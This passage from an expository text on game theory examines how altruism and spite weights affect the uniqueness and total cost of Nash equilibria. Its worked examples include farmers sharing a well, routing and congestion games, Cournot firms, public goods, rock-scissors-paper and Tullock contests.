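In practice, Rosen's condition can be checked using the matrix of derivatives of the weighted list (r_1F_1, …, r_nF_n). The condition holds if the sum of this matrix and its transpose is positive definite at every profile. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, extend the condition to some other games. Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, use a related approach for games in which people contribute to shared resources such as open-source software. They transform the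 game, without changing its equilibria, into a form for which they can prove uniqueness.

### When only one of the two parts holds

A game can have a monotone F but a total cost that is not convex, or a convex total cost but an F that is not monotone. Uniqueness then holds on one side of a threshold, which depends on how strongly one condition holds and how far the other is from holding.

Suppose first that F is strongly monotone, meaning that for some m > 0

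(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ m|x − y|²

for all x and y, where |x − y| is the distance between the profiles. Let C fail to be convex by at most L, so that the corresponding expression for ∇C is at least −L|x − y|². The expression for F^α is then at least ((1 − α)m − αL)|x − y|², and there is only one equilibrium as long as

α < m/(m + L).

Now suppose instead that C is strongly convex with constant μ, and that F fails to be monotone by at most ℓ. The same calculation gives a single equilibrium for

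α > ℓ/(ℓ + μ).

So altruism can destroy uniqueness or create it. Spite can also destroy it, because the convexity of C works against uniqueness when the weight is negative. If F is strongly monotone with constant m, and (∇C(x) − ∇C(y))·(x − y) is at most M|x − y|² with M > m, the argument still proves uniqueness for negative weights above −m/(M − m).

Strong monotonicity also limits how far the equilibrium can move when the altruism weight changes. If F^α is strongly monotone with constant m_α, the equilibria at weights α and β are at most |β − α|·H/m_α apart. Here H is the largest length of the vector ∇C − F, whose entries are the marginal harm each player does to the others.

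### Two farmers and a well

Two farmers pump water from the same well. Farmer i chooses an amount x_i between 0 and 1, and her own cost is

C_i = x_i²/2 − x_i + 0.6x_1x_2 + 1.

If the other farmer pumps nothing, she lowers her cost from 1 to 0.5 by pumping the full amount. The term 0.6x_1x_2 is the extra cost each farmer bears when both pump.

Her marginal cost at weight α is x_i − 1 + 0.6(1 + α)x_j, where x_j is the other farmer's amount. She therefore chooses

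x_i = 1 − 0.6(1 + α)x_j,

or zero if this is negative. If both farmers choose the same amount, it must be 1/(1.6 + 0.6α).

The selfish game satisfies its part of the condition, with m = 0.4. The total cost is

C = 1.5 + (x_1 + x_2 − 1)²/2 + 0.2x_1x_2,

and it is not convex. It reaches its minimum of 1.5 when one farmer pumps the full amount and the other nothing. There are two such optima, and the profile halfway between them costs 1.55. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The failure of convexity is L = 0.2, so the formula guarantees one equilibrium for α below 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

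In this game the threshold is exact. Above it, each farmer reacts so strongly to the other that two unequal equilibria appear in addition to the equal one.

| Weight α | Equilibria (x_1, x_2) | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.625, 0.625) | 1.609 |
| 0.5 | (0.526, 0.526) | 1.557 |
| 2/3 | every pair with x_1 + x_2 = 1 | from 1.5 to 1.55 |
| 0.8 | (0.481, 0.481), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.547, 1.5, 1.5 |
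| 1 | (0.455, 0.455), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.545, 1.5, 1.5 |

At α = 1 the farmers can get stuck at 1.545. The total would fall by 0.2d² if one farmer pumped d more and the other d less, but neither can make both changes alone.

With a small change to the costs, altruism makes the equilibrium unique. Let the interaction term be 1.5x_1x_2, and let each farmer's pumping also damage the other's land, adding 2x_j² to C_i. A farmer cannot affect the damage to her own land, so selfish farmers ignore this term. Selfish play has three equilibria: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). But the damage term makes the total cost strongly convex, with μ = 2, while F fails to be monotone by ℓ = 0.5. When α is above 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, there is only one equilibrium, in which the farmers pump equal amounts.

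### Unequal weights

Rosen's player weights are useful when the farmers are not equally altruistic. In the original game, let farmer i have weight α_i, so that her marginal cost is x_i − 1 + 0.6(1 + α_i)x_j. Her sensitivity to the other farmer's pumping is proportional to 1 + α_i. Choosing r_i = 1/(1 + α_i) makes the two sensitivities equal after rescaling, and Rosen's condition becomes

(1 + α_1)(1 + α_2)·0.6² < 1.

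With equal weights, this condition again gives the threshold of 2/3. Without rescaling, the test would require α_1 + α_2 to be below 4/3. Weights of 1 and 0.35 fail that test but pass Rosen's, since 2 × 1.35 × 0.36 = 0.972.

A full altruist and a selfish farmer also pass the test, at 0.72. In their only equilibrium, which is optimal, the altruist leaves the well to her neighbour. Two full altruists may instead get stuck in a worse equilibrium, at 1.545.

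The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give 1.08, which fails the condition, yet the game still has only one equilibrium. Solving the game directly shows that several equilibria exist only if both weights are at least 2/3.

### Negligible drivers

The condition is easiest to check in nonatomic congestion games, because only the load on each road matters. If the perceived cost c(t) + α·t·c′(t) rises with the load t on every road, then each road whose load differs between two profiles adds a positive amount to the sum in the definition of strict monotonicity.

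Milchtaich proves that there is exactly one set of equilibrium loads at every weight from 0 to 1, including 1, if costs and marginal social costs are both strictly increasing. The loads vary continuously with the weight over this range. Both results hold however steeply costs rise.

The requirement on marginal social cost can fail on roads that are close to a standstill. Suppose one unit of drivers chooses between two identical roads with cost c(t) = 1 − e^(−8t), which rises quickly and then levels off near 1. The marginal social cost falls once the load exceeds 1/4, since extra drivers can hardly make a jammed road slower. Selfish drivers always split evenly, at a total cost of 0.982. Above α = 1/3, uneven equilibria exist as well. In one of these at α = 1, about an eighth of the drivers take one road and travel fairly fast, while the rest take the other road, which is jammed. The total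 cost is 0.953, but the even split is still an equilibrium.

### Companies that split their traffic

In a splittable game, a company's marginal cost on a road depends on the total load and the company's own share of that load. This makes it harder to prove that there is only one equilibrium, except when costs are linear.

Let road e have cost a_e·t + b_e. Write u_ie for the difference between two profiles in company i's traffic on that road, and σ_e for the difference in the load. Then

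(F^α(x) − F^α(y))·(x − y) = the sum over roads of a_e[(1 − α)(u_1e² + … + u_Ne²) + (1 + α)σ_e²].

For weights from −1 up to but not including 1, this is positive unless every company sends the same traffic down every road whose cost rises with load. Milchtaich uses this sum of squares, through the game's potential, to prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if all costs are strictly increasing. That equilibrium varies continuously with α over the same range.

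Rosen's player weights extend this to companies with different altruism weights. With r_i = 1/(1 + α_i), the bracket becomes σ_e² plus the sum of ((1 − α_i)/(1 + α_i))u_ie², which is positive for any mixture of altruism weights strictly between −1 and 1. The same coefficients gave mixed populations a weighted potential in the atomic game with linear costs.

For nonlinear costs, Milchtaich's condition for N companies is

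−c′(t) < t·c″(t)/2 < ((N + 1)/(N − 1))·c′(t).

The left inequality means that marginal social cost is increasing. The right one limits how sharply the cost curve may bend upwards. If both hold on every road, there is only one equilibrium at each weight from 0 up to but not including 1.

To see why a sharp bend is a problem, suppose that one selfish company has all the traffic on a road. It withdraws one unit while the other N − 1 companies together add two. The first company's marginal cost, c + x_1c′, changes by c′ because the load is higher, by −c′ because its own traffic is lower, and by t·c″ because the curve is now steeper. The first two changes cancel, so its marginal cost rises by t·c″ even though it has less traffic on the road, which gives it a reason to withdraw more. The rise in the other companies' marginal costs works in the opposite direction, with a combined effect of 2c′(N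 + 1)/(N − 1). If t·c″ is larger than this, F is not monotone.

For costs of the form a·t^k + b, Milchtaich's condition becomes k < (3N + 1)/(N − 1). Altman and three co-authors had reached the same bound in 2002. The bound is 7 for two companies and 5 for three, and it approaches 3 from above as the number of companies grows. Linear, quadratic and cubic costs therefore meet the condition for any number of companies.

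For costs such as t² or t³, Milchtaich limits the result to interior equilibria, in which every company sends some traffic along each of its routes. The slope of these costs is zero at t = 0, so the strict inequalities fail on an empty road.

### The largest class of costs

Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, shows that this condition is unnecessary for costs that are twice continuously differentiable at zero, such as t² and t³. If two profiles differ on a road, every profile strictly between them puts a positive load on that road, so a zero slope at zero load can matter only at one of the two profiles themselves.

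Harks also finds the exact limit of what cost functions alone can guarantee. The costs considered never fall with load, and t·c(t) is always convex. Take any class of such costs that contains every positive multiple of its members and every version shifted by a constant. The class guarantees a unique equilibrium in all N-player splittable games if and only if each of its members satisfies

t·c″(t) ≤ (2(N + 1)/(N − 1))·c′(t)

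at all loads and has strictly increasing marginal social cost. The first requirement is Milchtaich's upper bound with equality allowed.

If marginal social cost is constant over some range, a single company with two identical roads can shift traffic between them without changing its cost, so it has a continuum of equilibria. For a curve that bends too sharply, Harks constructs one equilibrium and proves indirectly that there must be another. Under mild conditions, each equilibrium has a sign, +1 or −1, and the signs add up to 1, but the constructed equilibrium has sign −1. The signs also add up to 1 in the farmers' game above α = 2/3, where the two unequal equilibria each have sign +1 and the equal one has sign −1.

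These counterexamples can be ordinary road networks without cycles and with positive costs. With three companies, sixth-power costs are enough to produce more than one equilibrium. Non-constant polynomial costs of degree five or less with non-negative coefficients guarantee that there is only one.

Harks studies only selfish players, but half of the result also holds for altruists. For costs in Harks's class, F is strictly monotone and the total cost is convex, so by the theorem at the start there is only one equilibrium at every weight from 0 up to but not including 1.

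The other half does not carry over, because altruism makes room for steeper costs. Milchtaich's proof observes that the altruistic part of the marginal costs can only help, and then drops it. Keeping it gives a wider bound. On a road with load t, a change of u_i in each company's traffic, adding up to σ, contributes

(1 − α)c′·(u_1² + … + u_N²) + (1 + α)c′σ² + c″σ[(1 − α)(x_1u_1 + … + x_Nu_N) + αtσ].

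The worst case is again a road on which one company has all the traffic. Minimising the expression over the changes u_i shows that it stays positive if marginal social cost is increasing and

t·c″(t) < [2(N + 1) + 4Nα/(1 − α)]/(N − 1)·c′(t).

For power costs, this means that the exponent must lie below the following values:

| Number of companies | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
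| 2 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.25 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 4.56 | 7.89 |
| limit for very many | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Three selfish companies with sixth-power costs can therefore have several equilibria on some networks, but there is only one equilibrium if the companies share a weight above 1/7. With fourth-power costs, which are common in traffic models, there is only one equilibrium for any number of companies when α is at least 0.2.

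Increasing marginal social cost is also needed to guarantee a single equilibrium. Milchtaich gives an example with two identical companies and two resources, one of which is worth using but loses value as its load grows. Marginal social cost is not always increasing in this example, and there are exactly two equilibria at every weight in an interval around zero.

### Parallel roads

All these bounds have to work for every possible network. If each road leads directly from the origin to the destination, the upper limit on steepness is unnecessary. Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008), in *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, point out that a uniqueness proof by Orda and colleagues for selfish companies extends to altruistic ones. The companies may have different weights, provided all are below 1. (Azad and colleagues use the same scale as Caragiannis and colleagues, on which the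 condition is ξ < 0.5.)

Suppose the costs are strictly increasing and convex. Company i's marginal perceived cost on a road with load x is

c(x) + ((1 − α_i)x_i + α_ix)·c′(x).

For 0 ≤ α_i < 1, a company's marginal cost on a road rises with the road's load and with the company's own traffic x_i on it. In equilibrium, this marginal cost is the same on every road the company uses and at least as high on the roads it doesn't use.

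Suppose there were two equilibria with different loads, so that some roads are busier in the second. If a company's marginal cost is no higher in the second equilibrium, it cannot send more traffic down any of these busier roads. If its marginal cost is higher, it must send at least as much as before down all the other roads, which leaves no more than before for the busier ones. Either way, no company increases its total traffic on the busier roads, so they cannot be busier. The loads must therefore be equal, and a similar comparison shows that each company's traffic is the same too.

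### Strategies, loads and total cost

At α = 1 the loads may be unique even though the strategies are not. Suppose two companies that each control half of the traffic share Pigou's two roads. For any weight below 1 there is one equilibrium, in which both companies send the same amount down the first road. At α = 1 any division between the companies is an equilibrium as long as half of all the traffic uses the first road. One company may have that road to itself, at a cost of 0.25, while the other bears 0.5, or each may split its traffic evenly between the roads and bear 0.375. The total cost is 0.75 in every case.

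Milchtaich proves that this holds for all splittable games with linear costs. At α = 1, the total cost and the load on every road whose cost rises with use are unique, but the companies' strategies may not be. As a result, the total cost is a continuous function of the weight from −1 to 1 inclusive. In nonatomic games, too, only the loads are unique, because drivers with the same choice of routes can swap places without changing the loads.

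When α is greater than 1, even the loads can differ between equilibria. Azad and colleagues computed equilibria for two users who each have a direct link to the destination and another link to the other user's starting point. When both put 93 per cent of the weight on the other's cost, about thirteen times as much as on their own, all traffic takes the direct links in one equilibrium. In another, each user sends part of its traffic through the other's starting point, and both have higher costs.

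In one example, a company shares two identical roads with an equal amount of traffic from selfish drivers, each of negligible size. There is always an equilibrium in which the company and the drivers both split evenly between the roads. Once the company's α reaches 1, there are two more, in which the company takes one road and the drivers take the other. The load on each road and the total cost are the same in all three.

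### Finite games

In a finite game, players cannot move part of the way from one strategy to another, so the first-order condition does not apply to pure strategies. Even two drivers choosing between two identical roads have two pure equilibria, because either driver can take the left road while the other takes the right. Both equilibria have the same loads and total cost, but the earlier example with totals of 8 and 7 shows that this is not true in general.

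Letting players randomise makes the strategy sets convex, but the theorem still does not apply. A player's expected cost is linear in her own probabilities, so her marginal costs don't depend on them. If two profiles x and y differ only in her probabilities, (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is zero, so F is never strictly monotone. The total cost is convex only if each player's choice adds the same amount to it whatever the others do.

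*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) describes general uniqueness results as scarce, even for Nash equilibrium. A typical zero-sum game is known to have a unique equilibrium, and it stays unique at every weight below 1 because, as in matching pennies, altruism doesn't change the players' preferences. The equilibrium is also unique when each player has a dominant strategy, one that is best for her whatever the others do, but altruism can easily destroy that uniqueness.

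Suppose two players can each be careful or careless. If both are careful, each has a cost of 1. If both are careless, each has a cost of 2. If only one is careless, her cost is 0 and the other's is 4. Carelessness is dominant for selfish players, so the only equilibrium is for both to be careless. When both are careful, a player who becomes careless lowers her own cost by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so she stays careful if α is at least 1/3. When both are careless, a player who becomes careful raises her own cost by 2 and lowers the other's by 2, so she has no reason to change for any α up to 1. From α = 1/3 to α = 1, the game therefore has two equilibria: both players careful, with a total cost of 2, and both careless, with a total cost of 4.

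## Does total cost fall as the weight rises gradually?

If an equilibrium shifts smoothly as the weight changes, we can track how the total cost changes with it. Let y(α) be the equilibrium at weight α, and let y′ be the rate at which its strategies change with α. As α rises, the game stays the same except that every player's concern for the total cost grows equally.

Total cost can rise as the weight increases, even in a symmetric game with only one equilibrium. Every player in such a game is then worse off because they all care more about each other's costs. Whether total cost rises depends on how each player's marginal cost responds to the other players' moves.

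### A formula for the change

F^α = (1 − α)F + α∇C is the list of the players' marginal perceived costs. If no player is at the edge of her strategy set, these are all zero in equilibrium. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of F^α with respect to the players' strategies, evaluated at y(α).

A small rise in α has a direct effect on the marginal perceived costs, at the rate ∇C − F. This is the marginal harm that players do to others, which now counts for more. The players' moves have a further effect, Jy′. The two must cancel for the marginal perceived costs to stay at zero, so

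Jy′ = −(∇C − F).

From the definition of F^α, (1 − α)(∇C − F) = ∇C − F^α, and F^α is zero in equilibrium. Therefore

∇C = (1 − α)(∇C − F) = −(1 − α)Jy′.

The total cost changes at the rate ∇C·y′, which gives

dC/dα = −(1 − α)·y′ᵀJy′.

Milchtaich proves this identity in the paper on congestion games for any number of players and any smooth C, whether or not C is a sum of costs.

On Pigou's roads, J is the single number 1 + α, and the share of drivers on the first road changes at the rate −1/(1 + α)². The formula then gives dC/dα = −(1 − α)/(1 + α)³. Differentiating the total cost found earlier, 1 − α/(1 + α)², gives the same result.

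For the two farmers who share a well, J has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6(1 + α) off it. In the equal equilibrium each pumps x = 1/(1.6 + 0.6α), which changes at the rate −0.6x². Multiplying out gives

dC/dα = −0.72(1 − α)x³.

At α = 0 this is −0.176, so a weight of 0.1 should lower the total by a little less than 0.018. It actually falls by 0.016, from 1.609 to 1.594.

If J is positive definite, y′ᵀJy′ is positive for every nonzero y′, so the total cost falls whenever the equilibrium moves. If J is positive definite at every profile and the strategy sets are convex, F^α is strictly monotone, so there is only one equilibrium. The conditions on F and C that guaranteed a single equilibrium therefore also rule out harm from a gradual rise in altruism. In splittable congestion games, for example, companies with linear, quadratic or cubic costs cannot raise the total cost by becoming more altruistic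 together, however many companies there are.

When some players are at the edge of their strategy sets, the identity becomes an inequality. Comparing the first-order conditions at two nearby equilibria shows that the total cost falls at least as fast as the rate the formula gives.

Total cost falls as long as J is positive in the direction the equilibrium moves, even if J is not positive definite. Above α = 2/3, the farmers' J is no longer positive definite, but the equal equilibrium still improves because both farmers cut back together and J is positive in that direction.

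### A single equilibrium is not enough

Rosen's player weights, which extended the uniqueness theorem to more games, don't help here. Take a version of the earlier example in which influence runs one way. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 2, with costs

C_1 = x_1²/2 + 3x_1x_2 − 4x_1 − 2x_2 + 8,
C_2 = x_2²/2 − x_2 + x_1 + 1.

A selfish player 2 chooses x_2 = 1 whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply is x_1 = 1. This is the only equilibrium, and its total cost is 7.

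At α = 0.05 there is still only one equilibrium, at about (1.18, 0.92), but the total cost rises from 7.00 to 7.08. Player 2 cuts back because her activity raises player 1's cost. But player 1's best choice rises by 3 for every unit that player 2 gives up, and each extra unit of x_1 raises player 2's cost by one unit. Player 1's concern for player 2 offsets only part of this increase. Player 1's cost falls from 5.50 to 5.40, while player 2's rises from 1.50 to 1.68.

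At α = 0, the equilibrium moves in the direction y′ = (2, −1). The rows of J are (1, 3) and (0, 1), so y′ᵀJy′ = −1 and total cost rises at a rate of 1.

### Static stability

The formula needs derivatives. A more general result uses only the players' incentives to move away from the equilibrium and back.

Suppose all players in a symmetric game use the same strategy y, and they switch one by one to another strategy x. An equilibrium only guarantees that the first to switch does not gain. Milchtaich calls y stable if, for every x close to y, the players lose on average by switching, counting everyone from first to last. The strategy is definitely unstable if they gain on average for every nearby x. If they lose for some nearby strategies and gain for others, it is neither. This kind of stability is called static because it involves no assumption about how players adjust over time.

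When strategies are single numbers, we can check whether a symmetric equilibrium is stable by plotting a player's best choice against the choice that all the others make. This reaction curve crosses the 45-degree line at the equilibrium. With two players, the equilibrium is stable if the curve's slope there is less than 1 and unstable if it is greater than 1.

Milchtaich proved that the total cost falls strictly as the weight α rises through an interval if the strategy y(α) is stable at every weight in it, and rises strictly if y(α) is definitely unstable at every weight. The path of strategies must be continuous and must not keep returning to the same strategy, and the total cost must vary smoothly along it, but the strategies need not be equilibria.

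The core of the proof is short. Let the players move one by one from y to x, let D be the sum of the movers' changes in own cost, and let ΔC = C(x) − C(y). Each move also changes the total cost, and these changes add up to ΔC. The movers' perceived costs at weight α therefore rise by

(1 − α)D + αΔC

in all. On the way back from x to y, both D and ΔC change sign.

Now let y be the strategy at weight α and x the strategy at a slightly higher weight β. If both are stable, moving away from either one is costly:

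(1 − α)D + αΔC > 0,
−(1 − β)D − βΔC > 0.

If we multiply the upper line by 1 − β and the lower one by 1 − α, then add them, the terms in D cancel, leaving (α − β)ΔC > 0. Since β is larger than α, ΔC must be negative. For definitely unstable strategies, both inequalities are reversed, so ΔC must be positive.

The argument is complicated because stability only concerns nearby strategies, and how near they must be may depend on the weight. Milchtaich shows that, for almost every weight α, both inequalities hold for infinitely many ever smaller increases in α. The derivative of the total cost therefore cannot be positive at these weights, and smoothness extends the result to the whole interval.

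If the game has a potential function P, the average in the definition is the change in P. A profile is then stable exactly when it is a strict local minimum of (1 − α)P + αC. The theorem is hardly surprising in this case, because raising α puts more weight on C in the function the players are minimising.

### Players with different roles

When players have different roles, stability applies to the whole profile, and the average also covers every order in which the players could move. The theorem has the same form. The 2012 paper prints its conclusions the wrong way round, contrary to its own proof, but the congestion paper states them correctly. An equilibrium is stable if J is positive definite.

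This version is harder to satisfy because the players can move in different directions. Above α = 2/3, the farmers' equal equilibrium is stable if both must move to the same new amount, but it isn't stable as a profile, because they gain on average if one pumps slightly more and the other slightly less.

In a finite game between two players with distinct roles, a profile is stable only if each player would strictly lose by deviating alone, which rules out randomising. Pure equilibria don't move gradually as the weight rises, so the theorem is uninformative about such games. It is much more informative about symmetric finite games, where both players use the same mixed strategy.

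### Two firms and a tipping point

Milchtaich's first example is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much of the same good to produce and the price depends on their combined output Q. Production is free, and the price is

P(Q) = [(Q + 0.4)·ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2).

Profit is negative cost, so the total cost falls when profits rise. This is the example from the last section of two companies and a resource that loses value as its load grows. In both of its equilibria near α = 0, the firms produce equal amounts. Solving for them gives:

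| Weight α | Low-output equilibrium: output per firm | Profit per firm | High-output equilibrium: output per firm | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.187 | 5.19 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.268 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

In both equilibria, the firms produce more than would be best for them jointly. A firm that cares more about its rival produces less in response to any given output by that rival, so a rise in α lowers the whole reaction curve. At the low-output equilibrium, the curve is flatter than the 45-degree line, so lowering it moves the crossing point down and to the left. At the high-output equilibrium, the curve is steeper than the line, so lowering it moves the crossing point up and to the right, and each firm produces more as α rises.

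Spite has the opposite effects. Firms at the high-output equilibrium earn over 50% more if each gives the other's profit a weight of −0.01. Economists already knew that a firm that wants to beat its rival can earn more than a selfish competitor, but here both firms are equally spiteful and both gain.

None of this could happen if total revenue were a strictly concave function of total output, because every equilibrium would then be stable.

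The high-output equilibrium is a tipping point. If both selfish firms produce slightly more than 3.89, each wants to produce more still, and output keeps growing. If both produce slightly less, each wants to cut back, and they move towards the low-output equilibrium. Raising α from 0 to 0.01 moves the tipping point from 3.89 to 5.19. Two firms that each start at 4.5 would therefore keep increasing output if they were selfish, but would move to the low-output equilibrium if they were slightly altruistic. So altruism makes the high-output equilibrium worse, but it also lets firms reach the low-output one from higher starting outputs.

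### Contributions to a public good

Milchtaich's public good example works in the same way. Each person in a very large population decides how much to contribute. If the average contribution is y, the population produces φ(y) of the good, and a person who contributes x has own cost x − φ(y). The weight α applies to the amount of the good rather than to the sum of all costs. Each person has a negligible effect on the average, so she counts the marginal effect of her contribution, xφ′(y).

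A selfish person contributes nothing. With weight α, a contribution costs her 1 − α per unit and earns her αφ′(y) in her own estimation. She is willing to contribute an intermediate amount only if the two are equal, that is, if

φ′(y) = 1/α − 1.

As α rises, the right side falls, so φ′(y) must fall too. This requires a larger y if φ is concave, meaning each contribution adds less than the one before, and a smaller y if φ is convex.

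For instance, let φ(y) = 4y − y², which is concave for contributions between 0 and 1. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.3 increases the equilibrium contribution from 0.5 to 0.83. With the convex function φ(y) = 2y + y², the same increase in α reduces the contribution from 0.5 to 0.17.

With the convex function, giving nothing and giving everything are also equilibria at both weights. The intermediate equilibrium is a tipping point between them. If contributions rise slightly above it, a further contribution becomes more productive and everyone wants to give more. Because the tipping point falls from 0.5 to 0.17, a more altruistic population needs much smaller initial contributions before everyone wants to give everything.

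### Rock, scissors, paper

In rock-scissors-paper games with unequal stakes, altruism can lower payoffs at the only equilibrium, without any tipping point. Both players receive nothing if they choose the same action. Otherwise the winner gains and the loser loses, possibly by different amounts. The table gives the stakes in four games from Milchtaich's paper, winner's payoff first, and each player's average payoff at two weights. At every weight from just above −1 to just below 0.5, each game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players randomise over all three actions.

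| Game | Rock beats scissors | Scissors beats paper | Paper beats rock | Equilibrium | Payoff at α = 0 | Payoff at α = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6, −3 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | stable | 0.411 | 0.437 |
| B | 3, −6 | 2, −3 | 1, −2 | definitely unstable | −0.411 | −0.437 |
| C | 3, −2 | 2, −1 | 1, −2 | neither | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| D | 3, −2 | 2, −3 | 1, −2 | neither | −0.146 | −0.138 |

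In these games, stability depends on the two players' combined payoff in each kind of encounter. The equilibrium is stable if all three combined payoffs are positive and their square roots could be the sides of a triangle, as in game A, where the combined payoffs are 3, 1 and 1. It is unstable if all three are negative and the square roots of their absolute values could be the sides of a triangle, as in game B. At weight α, the combined perceived payoffs are 1 + α times the actual ones, so an equilibrium of this kind has the same stability at every weight above −1.

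Games A and B follow the theorem. The theorem does not apply to games C and D, because some encounters in them have a positive combined payoff and others a negative one. Altruism is harmful in C and helpful in D.

In game C, scissors is the kindest action, because an opponent playing rock gains 3 against it. Altruists are therefore drawn to scissors, and they keep mixing all three actions only if rock becomes common enough to offset that attraction. As α rises from 0 to 0.4, the equilibrium probability of rock rises from 0.34 to 0.49, while paper falls from 0.38 to 0.28 and scissors falls from 0.28 to 0.23 despite its greater appeal to altruists.

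With only two actions, or with three and an invertible payoff matrix, the payoff at an equilibrium that uses every action moves in one direction throughout as the weight rises. With four actions it can turn round. Milchtaich's example has the following payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 | −2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | 9 | −9 |
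| 4 | 9 | 2 | −4 | −5 |

At every weight α from 0 to 1, there is one equilibrium in which both players use all four actions. Each player's payoff there falls from 1.571 at α = 0 to 1.343 at α = 0.584, then rises to only 1.350 at α = 1, so two complete altruists do worse in this equilibrium than two selfish players. Both players choosing action 3 is also an equilibrium at every weight, and it gives each of them 9. But no gradual change in the weight leads from one equilibrium to the other.

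### Will anyone observe an unstable equilibrium?

One reply to these examples is that people won't stay at an unstable equilibrium for long, so altruism will rarely do harm in practice. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point about markets with his "correspondence principle", which holds that the conditions that make an equilibrium stable are often the same ones that give a change its normal effect.

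Milchtaich made this argument for biology in *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006), where α is the relatedness of two animals. The paper shows that if the animals' equilibrium strategies are evolutionarily stable, higher relatedness can only raise the fitness of both. In these games, evolutionary stability is the same as static stability. If every animal in a population inherits the same mixed strategy and it isn't evolutionarily stable, a mutant with a slightly different mixture can invade, so natural selection should remove the cases where higher relatedness lowers fitness.

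The reply is also convincing for the duopoly and the public good. No population will stay at a tipping point for long. In symmetric two-player games where strategies are single numbers, if an equilibrium is stable under repeated best replies, the reaction curve's slope there is between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium must also be statically stable.

But the reply assumes that players leave every equilibrium that fails the static test, and whether they do depends on how they adjust. Suppose each member of a large population always plays one action, and actions with above-average payoffs spread. Biologists call this process the replicator dynamics. In a rock-scissors-paper game, a population that starts with all three actions converges to the equilibrium if the equilibrium payoff is positive, and moves away from it if the payoff is negative.

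In game C, both the real and the perceived payoffs are positive at every weight between −1 and 0.5. The population therefore returns to the equilibrium after any disturbance that leaves all three actions in use, but altruism lowers everyone's payoff at that equilibrium. In game D, altruism helps, but the population moves away from the equilibrium. Milchtaich concludes that stability under the replicator dynamics does not make harm from altruism unlikely.

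The same equilibrium of game C can persist or disappear depending on what individuals inherit or learn. The population settles at the equilibrium if each individual plays a single action, but not necessarily if every individual plays the equilibrium mixture. In that case, a mutant that plays slightly more rock and less paper can invade, because it does as well as non-mutants do against non-mutants and better than they do against other mutants.

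The same problem arises in games with continuous strategies. The game above with one-way influence has a single equilibrium at α = 0, and players reach it from any starting point. Player 2 settles at 1 whatever player 1 does, and then player 1 does too. This happens whether they take turns choosing best replies or gradually adjust their strategies to lower their own costs. Yet the equilibrium is not statically stable, and a little altruism raises the total cost.

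*Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) shows that in such games, if J is positive definite, the equilibrium is stable under gradual adjustment, whatever the players' relative speeds. The converse is false, and when players instead take turns choosing best replies, neither static stability nor stability under that process implies the other. Samuelson's principle therefore holds for static stability, but an equilibrium can persist without being statically stable. Dismissing the harmful cases requires some account of how the players learn or evolve.

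### Contests for a prize

In some games every equilibrium is provably stable, so there is no need to check each one. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) shows this for contests such as two firms lobbying for the same licence. The firms invest x_1 and x_2, and firm 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability x_1/(x_1 + x_2). Each firm pays for its investment whether it wins or loses.

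Any increase in one firm's probability of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so a firm that gives weight α to its rival's result values winning over losing at only 1 − α. It acts like a selfish firm competing for a smaller prize. Giving weight to its rival's spending doesn't change its choice, because it can't control that spending.

If an investment of x costs x^d, with d at least 0.5, each firm invests

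((1 − α)/(4d))^(1/d),

and together they spend (1 − α)/(2d) on winning a prize of 1. With d = 1, two selfish firms each invest a quarter and so use up half the value of the prize. At α = 0.5 they use up a quarter of it. At α = −1 they spend as much as the prize is worth, and neither gains anything from the contest on average.

The formula for dC/dα extends this to firms with different costs, without any need to solve for the equilibrium. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the off-diagonal entries of J are equal and opposite. They cancel in y′ᵀJy′, leaving

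J_11·(y_1′)² + J_22·(y_2′)².

The diagonal entries are positive if costs are convex, so the expression is positive whenever the equilibrium moves. Altruism lowers the total cost and spite raises it. Milchtaich and Zahojay also show that both firms reduce their investment as α rises, even if one has much lower costs than the other.

The result still holds when the firms don't know which official to lobby. Suppose one of two officials will make the decision, and each firm receives an independent private tip about which one, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If costs are linear, a selfish firm invests about 0.179 in the official its tip names and 0.029 in the other. At weight α, each firm invests 1 − α times these amounts, so its real payoff rises linearly with α until, at α = 1, neither firm spends anything and each wins half the time.

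## When is every equilibrium at a higher weight at least as good?

Suppose two towns have identical roads and traffic, but the drivers in one town are more altruistic. We want to know whether the more altruistic town has a total cost no higher than the other's, whichever equilibrium each town has reached. We can learn little about this from a gradual rise in the weight, because the towns may be at equilibria that no gradual change connects. We can also compare equilibria this way in finite games, where they cannot shift gradually.

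An equilibrium at a higher weight can easily be worse than one at a lower weight. In the earlier game where two players choose left or right, two selfish players may both choose left, at a total cost of 2, while two altruists both choose right, at a total cost of 4. But in large classes of games, including many models of traffic, this never happens.

### Comparing potential minimisers

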